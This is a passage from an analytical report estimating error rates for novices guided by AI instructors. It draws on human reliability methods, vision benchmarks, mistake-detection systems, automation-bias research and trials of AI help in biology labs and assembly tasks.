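SPAR-H thus has two ways to account for the same help, which give success rates of 21% and 48%. Using both would reduce the HEP for each judgement to 0.005 and raise the success rate to 53%, but it would count the same benefit twice.

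Instructor errors quickly cancel the gain from the AI's help with diagnosis, because they can occur at all 200 steps while the help applies to only 20. At an instructor error rate of about 0.0095 per step, or roughly two errors per build, the beginner would do no better than with correct instructions and no help with judgements. The rate must stay near 0.0005 if instructor errors are to ruin no more than a tenth of the builds that would otherwise succeed.

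Stress has an effect of similar size. If working with the AI put the beginner under high stress, SPAR-H would double the HEPs for both kinds of step, and the chance of success would fall from 48% to 23% even if every instruction were right.

Bye (2026) writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a discussion paper from the Halden project, that AI engineers are satisfied with answers that are correct 94% of the time, while acceptable failure rates in nuclear process control are around one in a million. A printer kit is far less demanding than a reactor, but 94% per step would still be far too low, because the chance of getting 200 correct instructions in a row would be about four in a million.

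### How reliably current models see

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that people find easy. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four similar questions, and 58% include an image. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when given four tries at each question, those five had an average chance of only 85.8% of getting every try in a family right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

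Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time. At a workbench, an AI that made this kind of error could approve a cable plugged into the socket next to the right one. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail. An AI instructor that did this might describe the usual version of a kit to someone who has bought a revised one.

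Asking again about the same picture may not help. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and at least one of four tries was right only 97.9% of the time, so nearly all of its errors persisted across tries. Slightly changing the question helped much more, because a model that failed one version was only a little more likely than usual to fail the others. So a new photograph from another angle might be a better check than a repeated question, although Kelly and colleagues varied things like names and layout and did not test this directly.

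A second AI model is not a fully independent checker either, because different models tended to fail on the same question within a family. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 8,573 failures of visual reasoning by 24 models. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. The most common cause, at 21%, was missing the decisive visual cue.

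The AI may still see some things better than the beginner. *FlowBench* (2026) compares people and models on spatial questions about real scenes. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relations correctly, such as which object is closer, while people answered 87.2% correctly. On questions with a threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that an AI could be useful for judging gaps and distances. Kelly and colleagues found that counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models, so it would be sensible to let the beginner count the screws.

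An AI instructor's strengths also depend on its model. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, 16% of the items had not been solved by any of the eight models in any of three runs.

Tasks that require repeatedly looking back at a picture, such as tracing a path or scanning for small regions, have been much harder for AI models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of these tasks, while people solved 96.1%. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now. Following one wire through a bundle is a task of this kind, so an analyst should test whether the AI can do it rather than assume so.

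Speed also matters when an AI gives instructions live. On Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, giving Gemini 4 Carbon less time to reason lowered its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Faster replies may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when the AI has to identify what the camera shows, but much more when it has to calculate a setting.

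If the AI alone made all 20 judgements in the printer kit, using photographs, at the single-try error rates of the five best models (2.2% to 4.4%), the beginner would complete the kit 24% to 37% of the time. This calculation is also conditional, and it leaves out all other instructor errors. The error rates could be too high for the kit, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. They could also be too low, because the test includes text questions, which models answer more accurately, and its pictures already show the details needed to answer.

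### Catching the beginner's mistakes on video

To act as a checker, an AI must also follow work as it happens. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a review of assistants that use first-person video, explains that this is difficult because an action that looks plausible by itself can be wrong if it comes too early or too late.

Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, built a system that compares a person's actions with written instructions during the work. It receives one frame per second from a camera on the person's head. Every five seconds of video it checks whether the person has finished an action, and if so it matches the action to an instruction and classifies it as correct or as a type of mistake. Feldman and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on videos of five cooking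 tasks and tested it on 58 others. These are the results for their better design:

| Type of mistake | Number in the test | Share found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step done differently from the instruction | 33 | 85% | 88% |
| Attempt that fails to achieve the step's goal | 19 | 58% | 55% |
| Extra action that no instruction asks for | 16 | 81% | 65% |

Feldman and colleagues call the mistakes in the second row slips, a term they use more broadly than James Reason does, to cover any failed attempt that needs repair. Slips matter most to a beginner, and the system missed 8 of the 19. That is close to THERP's estimate that a partner who reads out the steps will miss half. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 66%. Nearly half of the system's warnings about slips were wrong, and a beginner who trusts a false warning may take apart something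 that was correct.

The system found 98% of omitted steps, but it could confirm an omission only after the video ended, because the person might still do the step later. Someone assembling a kit might therefore learn about a forgotten washer only after closing the frame.

Training on examples of mistakes accounted for most of the difference. The same model scored 8.9% without this training and 84.1% with it, on a measure that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms. An AI instructor would have no such examples for a new procedure, though a larger model might need them less. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents broader training and test material, with 2,458 videos of cooking, fitness, object handling and everyday tasks, and 47,775 examples of instructions, feedback and corrections.

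An imperfect checker can still help if it misses different things from the person it checks. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person spots 80% of hazards and a weak AI spots 60%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 8% of hazards. The 80% and 60% are assumptions, and independence is doubtful for a beginner, whose hand may hide a screw from both the beginner and the AI.

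Suppose a camera check misses 42% of errors in the plain steps of the printer kit, as the cooking system did with failed attempts, and the beginner repairs every error it finds. If each judgement has a 0.01 probability of error, the instructor makes no errors and false warnings do no harm, the check would raise the success rate from 48% to 65%. With an instructor error probability of 0.001 per step, the success rate with the check would be 53%, and with 0.005 it would be 24%. In this calculation, the camera doesn't catch instructor errors because it compares the beginner's actions with the instruction, even when the instruction is wrong.

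### When the beginner cannot tell that the advice is wrong

A wrong instruction does harm only if the person follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that an automated system did not flag and have acted on its incorrect advice. The causes include missing the signs of an error and believing that the system has better judgement. This belief is usually reasonable for a beginner, so the cases where it is wrong are hard to spot.

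*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) distinguishes people who give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one from people who were already wrong and also received wrong advice. Research on experts mostly concerns the first case. A guided beginner often has no view about the step, and so has no right answer to give up.

Explanations may not solve this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. Expressions of doubt would be more useful, but models do not give them reliably. Kelly and colleagues report that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging, so it is unknown whether models hedge more when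 they are wrong.

An analyst can represent both trust and distrust with the four branches that *PSA Integration*, part of an online collection on AI in nuclear operations, proposes for each decision. The AI is right or wrong, and the person follows or overrides it. For a guided beginner, the probability of a failure at one step is then

failure = q × f + (1 − q) × r

where q is the chance that the instruction is wrong, f is the chance that the beginner follows a wrong instruction, and r is the chance that the beginner rejects a right one and so spoils the step.

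Suppose q, the chance that an instruction is wrong, is 0.005. A beginner who follows every instruction gets through 200 steps without a failure from wrong advice 37% of the time. A sceptical beginner who catches half of the wrong instructions but also rejects one right instruction in a hundred succeeds only 8% of the time. Because right instructions are so much more common, scepticism helps this second beginner only if they reject fewer than about one in 400 of them. They would do better to question a doubtful instruction, check the manual or test the part, because checking a right instruction takes only time.

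### Extending the methods to people and AI

Specialists disagree about how much the methods must change. Bye argues that AI may not create new kinds of human failure beyond those already known from automation. What matters is the person's role, and most modern methods start from the person, so analysts can still use them. *Report 5*, from the same online collection as the four branches, takes the opposite view after working through three methods:

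- SPAR-H could have extra multipliers for the reliability of the AI and for how well the operator's trust matches it. But its rules for dependence cannot handle a response that depends on both an earlier action and the AI's advice.
- IDHEAS-ECA already has a function for coordination, and an analyst could add automation bias as a way for decisions to fail.
- ATHEANA looks for situations that push people towards an error, and wrong advice that makes a harmful action look correct would be one of them.

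*Report 5* favours IDHEAS-ECA. The method fits this case less closely than it may seem, because the NRC defines its "interteam coordination" function as coordination between several teams, which is different from one person taking instructions from a machine.

The difference in roles also limits how far Bye's argument applies. He worries that operators who monitor an AI and may need to step in will lose their skills. He even suggests what he calls a wild idea, an AI that randomly mixes good and bad advice to keep operators alert. That would make no sense for a guided beginner, who carries out the advice and has no skills to lose or to use in checking it.

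None of these proposals includes measured values. *Report 5* calls all its numbers illustrative and states that, as of April 2026, no data existed from evaluations of AI in nuclear work. *Human Reliability Analysis*, another page in the collection, lists three new human failure events but gives no error rates for them: following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice, and accepting invented information as fact.

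In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri calculate human error probabilities for the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. In their model, high stress and poor attention raise the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. But the basic probabilities and multipliers come from earlier work on human error, and the software was conventional automation. They leave how an AI can fail, and how likely it is to fail, to future research.

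Researchers would have to measure q, f and r separately for guided beginners, because an overall success rate cannot show whether bad advice, misplaced trust or clumsy execution caused a failure. They could do this by planting a known number of wrong instructions in a harmless procedure and recording what beginners do at each one.

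## Trials of beginners guided by AI

Several trials have measured how often beginners succeed with an AI's help, though most count finished tasks, not errors per step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks but no AI. The 77 in the model group could also use the leading language models (AI systems that answer questions in text) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

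Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks used low-hazard materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, so the trial bears directly on the debate about AI risk.

### Few people finished

The main measure was success in three core tasks: growing cells in culture, assembling specified pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), and so did five in the internet group (6.6%). The results for the separate tasks were as follows:

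| Task | Internet group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |

The difference in cell culture came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.059). The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

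Nine successes in the core sequence are too few to compare the groups well. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it, but is unlikely to quadruple it.

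Under the compounding formula, a 1.4-fold gain in the success rate implies a much larger reduction in errors on an easy task than on a hard one. Raising success from 50% to 70% requires cutting spoiling errors by about half, while raising it from 10% to 14% requires cutting them by only 15%.

### Goals without procedures

Hong and colleagues gave participants goals, such as a number of living cells to deliver, but no procedures. Participants had to work out how to reach them, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without instruction. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes these conditions as intentionally very challenging in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

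People in the model group could get step-by-step guidance only if they asked for it and recognised a usable answer. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the group never uploaded a picture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. Those who used the models most did not clearly do better at cell culture than those who used them least.

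A failure in this trial can therefore come from a bad plan, wrong advice, lack of time, clumsy handling or absence. Hong and colleagues counted 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failing any task they had not completed. Leaving these people out changes the core result very little, to 6.3% with models and 7.8% without, but it widens the gap in cell culture to 79.7% against 62.5%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.025).

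### Where people stopped

Hong and colleagues also followed participants through 22 stages of the last four tasks. The share of participants who reached a given stage was higher in the model group for every stage except final success in cloning. The 21 results favoring the model group are not independent, because a group that gets more people through an early stage will tend to stay ahead later.

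Each task also had a milestone that was easier to reach than full success. In cell culture, the milestone was one successful round of growing and transferring the cells, and full success required three in a row. In the internet group, 49 people reached the milestone and 42 of them fully succeeded. In the model group, 58 reached it and 53 fully succeeded. About four fifths of the failures in both groups came before the first successful round. People who had done the work correctly once could usually repeat it, much as the students in the Idaho simulators lost most of their disadvantage after a session or two.

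Only 18 people in the internet group and 22 in the model group reached the cloning milestone. Of these, 14 in the internet group and 12 in the model group succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 58.5% for the internet group and 85.5% for the model group on this task, by far their least accurate forecast.

A later analysis locates many of these failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared the model group's requests for materials with their laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original count had 56 people requesting the right materials, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle, since only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several alternatives, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The corrected counts are:

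| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining | Lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | – |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right inputs in their last attempt | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had chosen the wrong inputs, a mistake that careful handling could not have fixed. Choosing the inputs was a computational problem that the models might have been expected to solve, but they often gave incorrect advice. This choice stopped 45% of the people who reached it. In a long procedure, it would reduce the chance of success as much as 60 plain steps with an HEP of 0.01 each.

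Participants also failed to recover from their errors. They could submit their products for analysis every day and get results within 24 hours, so many had evidence that something was wrong. But someone who gets a bad result still has to work out which of many choices caused it, and may have only the model that gave the wrong advice to ask.

### What the trial implies about errors per step

Handling errors were still common among participants with a sound plan. Of the 29 who used the right inputs and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues give 41% as the highest plausible success rate for the hands-on part, because nobody knows how the other participants would have done with the right plan.

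Converting a 41% success rate into an HEP requires assuming a number of steps. If each person made one attempt at 100 steps and any error caused failure, the HEP would be 0.009 per step. With 50 steps it would be 0.018, and with 200 it would be 0.004. If each person had two independent attempts at the 100 steps, the HEP would be about 0.015, because the success rate on each attempt would be below 41%. These values are all in or near the range that THERP and the Idaho experiments suggest for trained or partly trained people. The agreement is weak evidence, since assuming a different number of steps would change the HEP several-fold.

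The first task tests handling more directly. Participants had to pipette 15 samples, each within 5% of its target, with consistent repeats. The median number of attempts was 5 in the model group and 8 in the internet group. If the chance of success stayed the same across attempts, these medians would imply success rates of about 13% and 8% per attempt, and an HEP of roughly 0.13 to 0.15 per sample.

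That is more than ten times THERP's figure for misreading a meter. Part of the reason is the narrow tolerance. The calculation also ignores learning, and the samples are far from independent, because someone who uses the pipette incorrectly will spoil most of them. Still, the result shows that "measure out this amount" can be much harder for a beginner to follow than "open this valve", although both are single steps. In Idaho, too, people made far more errors when setting a control to a point on a scale than when switching something on.

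Success in the core tasks was concentrated in relatively few people. Only participants who succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. Nine people across the two groups did both, whereas about four would have if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other. Dropouts do not explain the difference, because the expected number is still only about four among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

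Statistical models that allowed for differences between individuals predicted the results much better than models that did not. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of success at cell culture. A success rate of 5% or 6% therefore does not mean that every beginner had the same small chance.

### Comparison with the methods' predictions

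SPAR-H's predictions for a task like these depend mainly on how the analyst rates the instructions. Suppose that each task is a single human failure event with both diagnosis and action, that experience is low, and that all other factors are normal. SPAR-H then predicts:

| Rating of the instructions | Predicted success per task |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 90% |
| Available, but poor | 49% |
| Incomplete | 31% |
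| Not available | 14% |

In the model group, the success rate for cell culture (69%) was between the values in the first two rows, while the rates for cloning, virus production and RNA measurement (10% to 18%) were close to the value in the last row. The participants' conversations with the models fit this pattern. Hong and colleagues report that the models gave workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but frequently gave wrong answers in the cloning task.

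This agreement is easy to find once the results are known, but it would have been hard to use for prediction. Assuming independence, an analyst who expected the models to give competent instructions would have predicted that 73% of the group would complete all three core tasks, but only 5% did. HEART is also hard to use for prediction. Its task type for complex work gives an HEP of 0.48 when the full effect of inexperience is applied, and adding half of the effect of unfamiliarity makes failure almost certain.

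SPAR-H is least accurate in how it accounts for available time. Eight weeks might well count as "expansive" for at least the tasks that participants could begin early, and the multiplier of 0.01 for expansive time would then raise the predicted success rate to 95%, even with no instructions. In the internet group, only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Extra time evidently helped people who could not tell what had gone wrong much less than SPAR-H predicts.

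The specialists' forecasts were too optimistic, as were several of the HEPs for the hardest emergencies at Halden. But beginners did better at cell culture than Hong and colleagues had anticipated, although many had expected it to need hands-on teaching from an experienced person. Both results suggest caution about judging from a description alone how hard a task will be for a beginner.

### Better results at a computer

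*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit for answering questions and solving problems on a computer. In the trial, 57 beginners worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some for up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet, while the other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, worked under one condition.

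Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, rising from about 5% without them to over 17%. The headline result, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. On three of the four sets with results from experts, beginners with models outscored experts who had only the internet.

The results contrast with those of the laboratory trial partly because, in a computer task, the model can produce the finished answer and the person only has to pass it on. At a bench, the person must also find the materials, carry out the work and notice when it goes wrong, and failure at any of these steps can cancel the benefit of good advice. Scoring each question also gives credit for partial success, whereas requiring people to complete three long tasks does not.

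But the contrast is only partly between knowledge and handling. Choosing the inputs for cloning was also done at a computer, and nearly half of those who tried it with similar models got it wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them. The beginners sometimes rejected right answers or failed to obtain them, as well as following wrong ones. An accuracy of just over 17% is a large improvement over 5%, but it is still far too low for anybody who needs to make a long series of correct decisions.

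The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an intermediate case, in which non-experts wrote a laboratory protocol. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Transformer's article about AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, reports that people using models were almost five times as likely as people using only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. It also cites internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Writing a protocol is more like Zhang and colleagues' tasks than like carrying one out, so the gain in protocol writing does not contradict the small effect in the 2025 trial.

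A smaller experiment, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared an AI reasoning model with the internet alone as aids for staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Hong and colleagues classify it as a pilot study with ten or fewer participants. Like the 14 crews at Halden, the group was too small to reveal an error rate of a few per cent.

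### Repair, assembly and surgical instruments

Trials outside biology resemble the printer kit more closely, and some compare beginners directly with experts. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people helped a robot recover from failures by steering it remotely, fetching an object or repairing its hardware. They followed requests that language models had written in advance. Experts succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (73.9%) and novices in 161 of 280 (57.5%).

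Novices failed in 43% of trials and experts in 26%. The ratio of about 1.6 is close to the 1.5 between students and operators on the simpler Idaho simulator, but both rates were far higher than in Idaho. Each trial was a whole job with one written request, so the rates are not HEPs for single steps. The experts' high failure rate suggests that unclear requests or difficult jobs caused many of the failures and that inexperience added to them. Novices did somewhat better with the models' requests than with requests from human writers in all three kinds of job, though the two sets of results came from separate studies.

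Showing people what to do may speed them up more than it reduces their errors. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) compared a paper manual with augmented reality, which displays instructions and animations over the wearer's view of the real objects. Each participant used both to assemble surgical instruments in a simulated operation. They were significantly faster with augmented reality, but error rates did not differ significantly. Less experienced staff benefited most, with a turning point at four to six previous uses. If that is typical, a beginner who performs a procedure once gets the full benefit of such guidance, while someone who repeats it every week soon needs it little.

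Good instructions can also fail because people lose their place in them. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants assembled, operated and repaired household products using manuals and AI-rewritten instructions. In one assembly task, advertisements on the web page repeatedly took people away from a clear manual, and several skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. Their error rates would not apply to sighted beginners, who don't face the same obstacles, but anyone who has to move between an instructor and the work can skip steps in the same way.

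Step accuracy in that experiment also needs careful interpretation, because one error made every later step count as wrong. Under this rule, someone with an HEP of 0.05 per step would score 61% on average in a 20-step task, although 95% of the steps would be right if each were judged separately. An analyst who took the remaining 39% as the error rate per step would overestimate the HEP almost eightfold.

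*AssemblyLens* (2026) is one of the few studies to count errors in the instructions themselves. An AI system wrote assembly instructions from 34 furniture manuals, and 31 of the 34 sets met the technical criteria. Two of the other three contained unsupported but fairly harmless statements, such as a ban on power drills. The third left out a detail about tightening locking nuts, which could matter. Counting that omission as harmful and assuming 20 steps per manual, the instructor error rate is about 0.0015 per step. At that rate, roughly three quarters of 200-step procedures would contain no harmful errors. This estimate rests on a single error. An AI working without review would probably do worse, because reviewers had already corrected the output of the system's earlier stages.

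To learn how guidance affects recovery, researchers must also record what happens after an error. *RegulAR* (2026) compares two guides for kitchen work. Each participant completed one task with a headset guide that displayed only the current step, and another with a guide that tracked the whole task, recognised errors and recommended what to do next. The study records breakdowns, recognition of errors and recovery separately, so its results can show whether a guide prevents errors or helps people repair them.

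### Results from models since surpassed

The two main biology studies used models that their developers have since surpassed. Participants in the laboratory trial began with models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, and Claude Opus 4 became available only halfway through their study. Both studies therefore measured the benefit of mid-2025 models, which was large for tasks at a computer and small in the laboratory.

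METR (2026) calls the result of the laboratory trial a snapshot and notes that four new leading models appeared during the trial. METR evaluates AI systems, and one of its researchers helped run the trial. It proposes a new trial about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, but money was less of an obstacle than finding people able to run such a study. METR also warns that a trial could overestimate or underestimate the real effect. For example, participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other developers may later build tools that make it more useful.

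Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the cloning task and cope better with badly worded questions. These findings concern only the models' advice, and in November 2026 the researchers could only suggest that a trial with newer models might find a larger benefit. The counts from 2025 give a rough idea of what better advice alone could achieve. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right inputs and method, and had then done as well at the bench as the 29 who actually used them, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded, or 32% instead of 16%. Raising the success rate much further would require an AI instructor that also gets more people started and reduces their handling errors.
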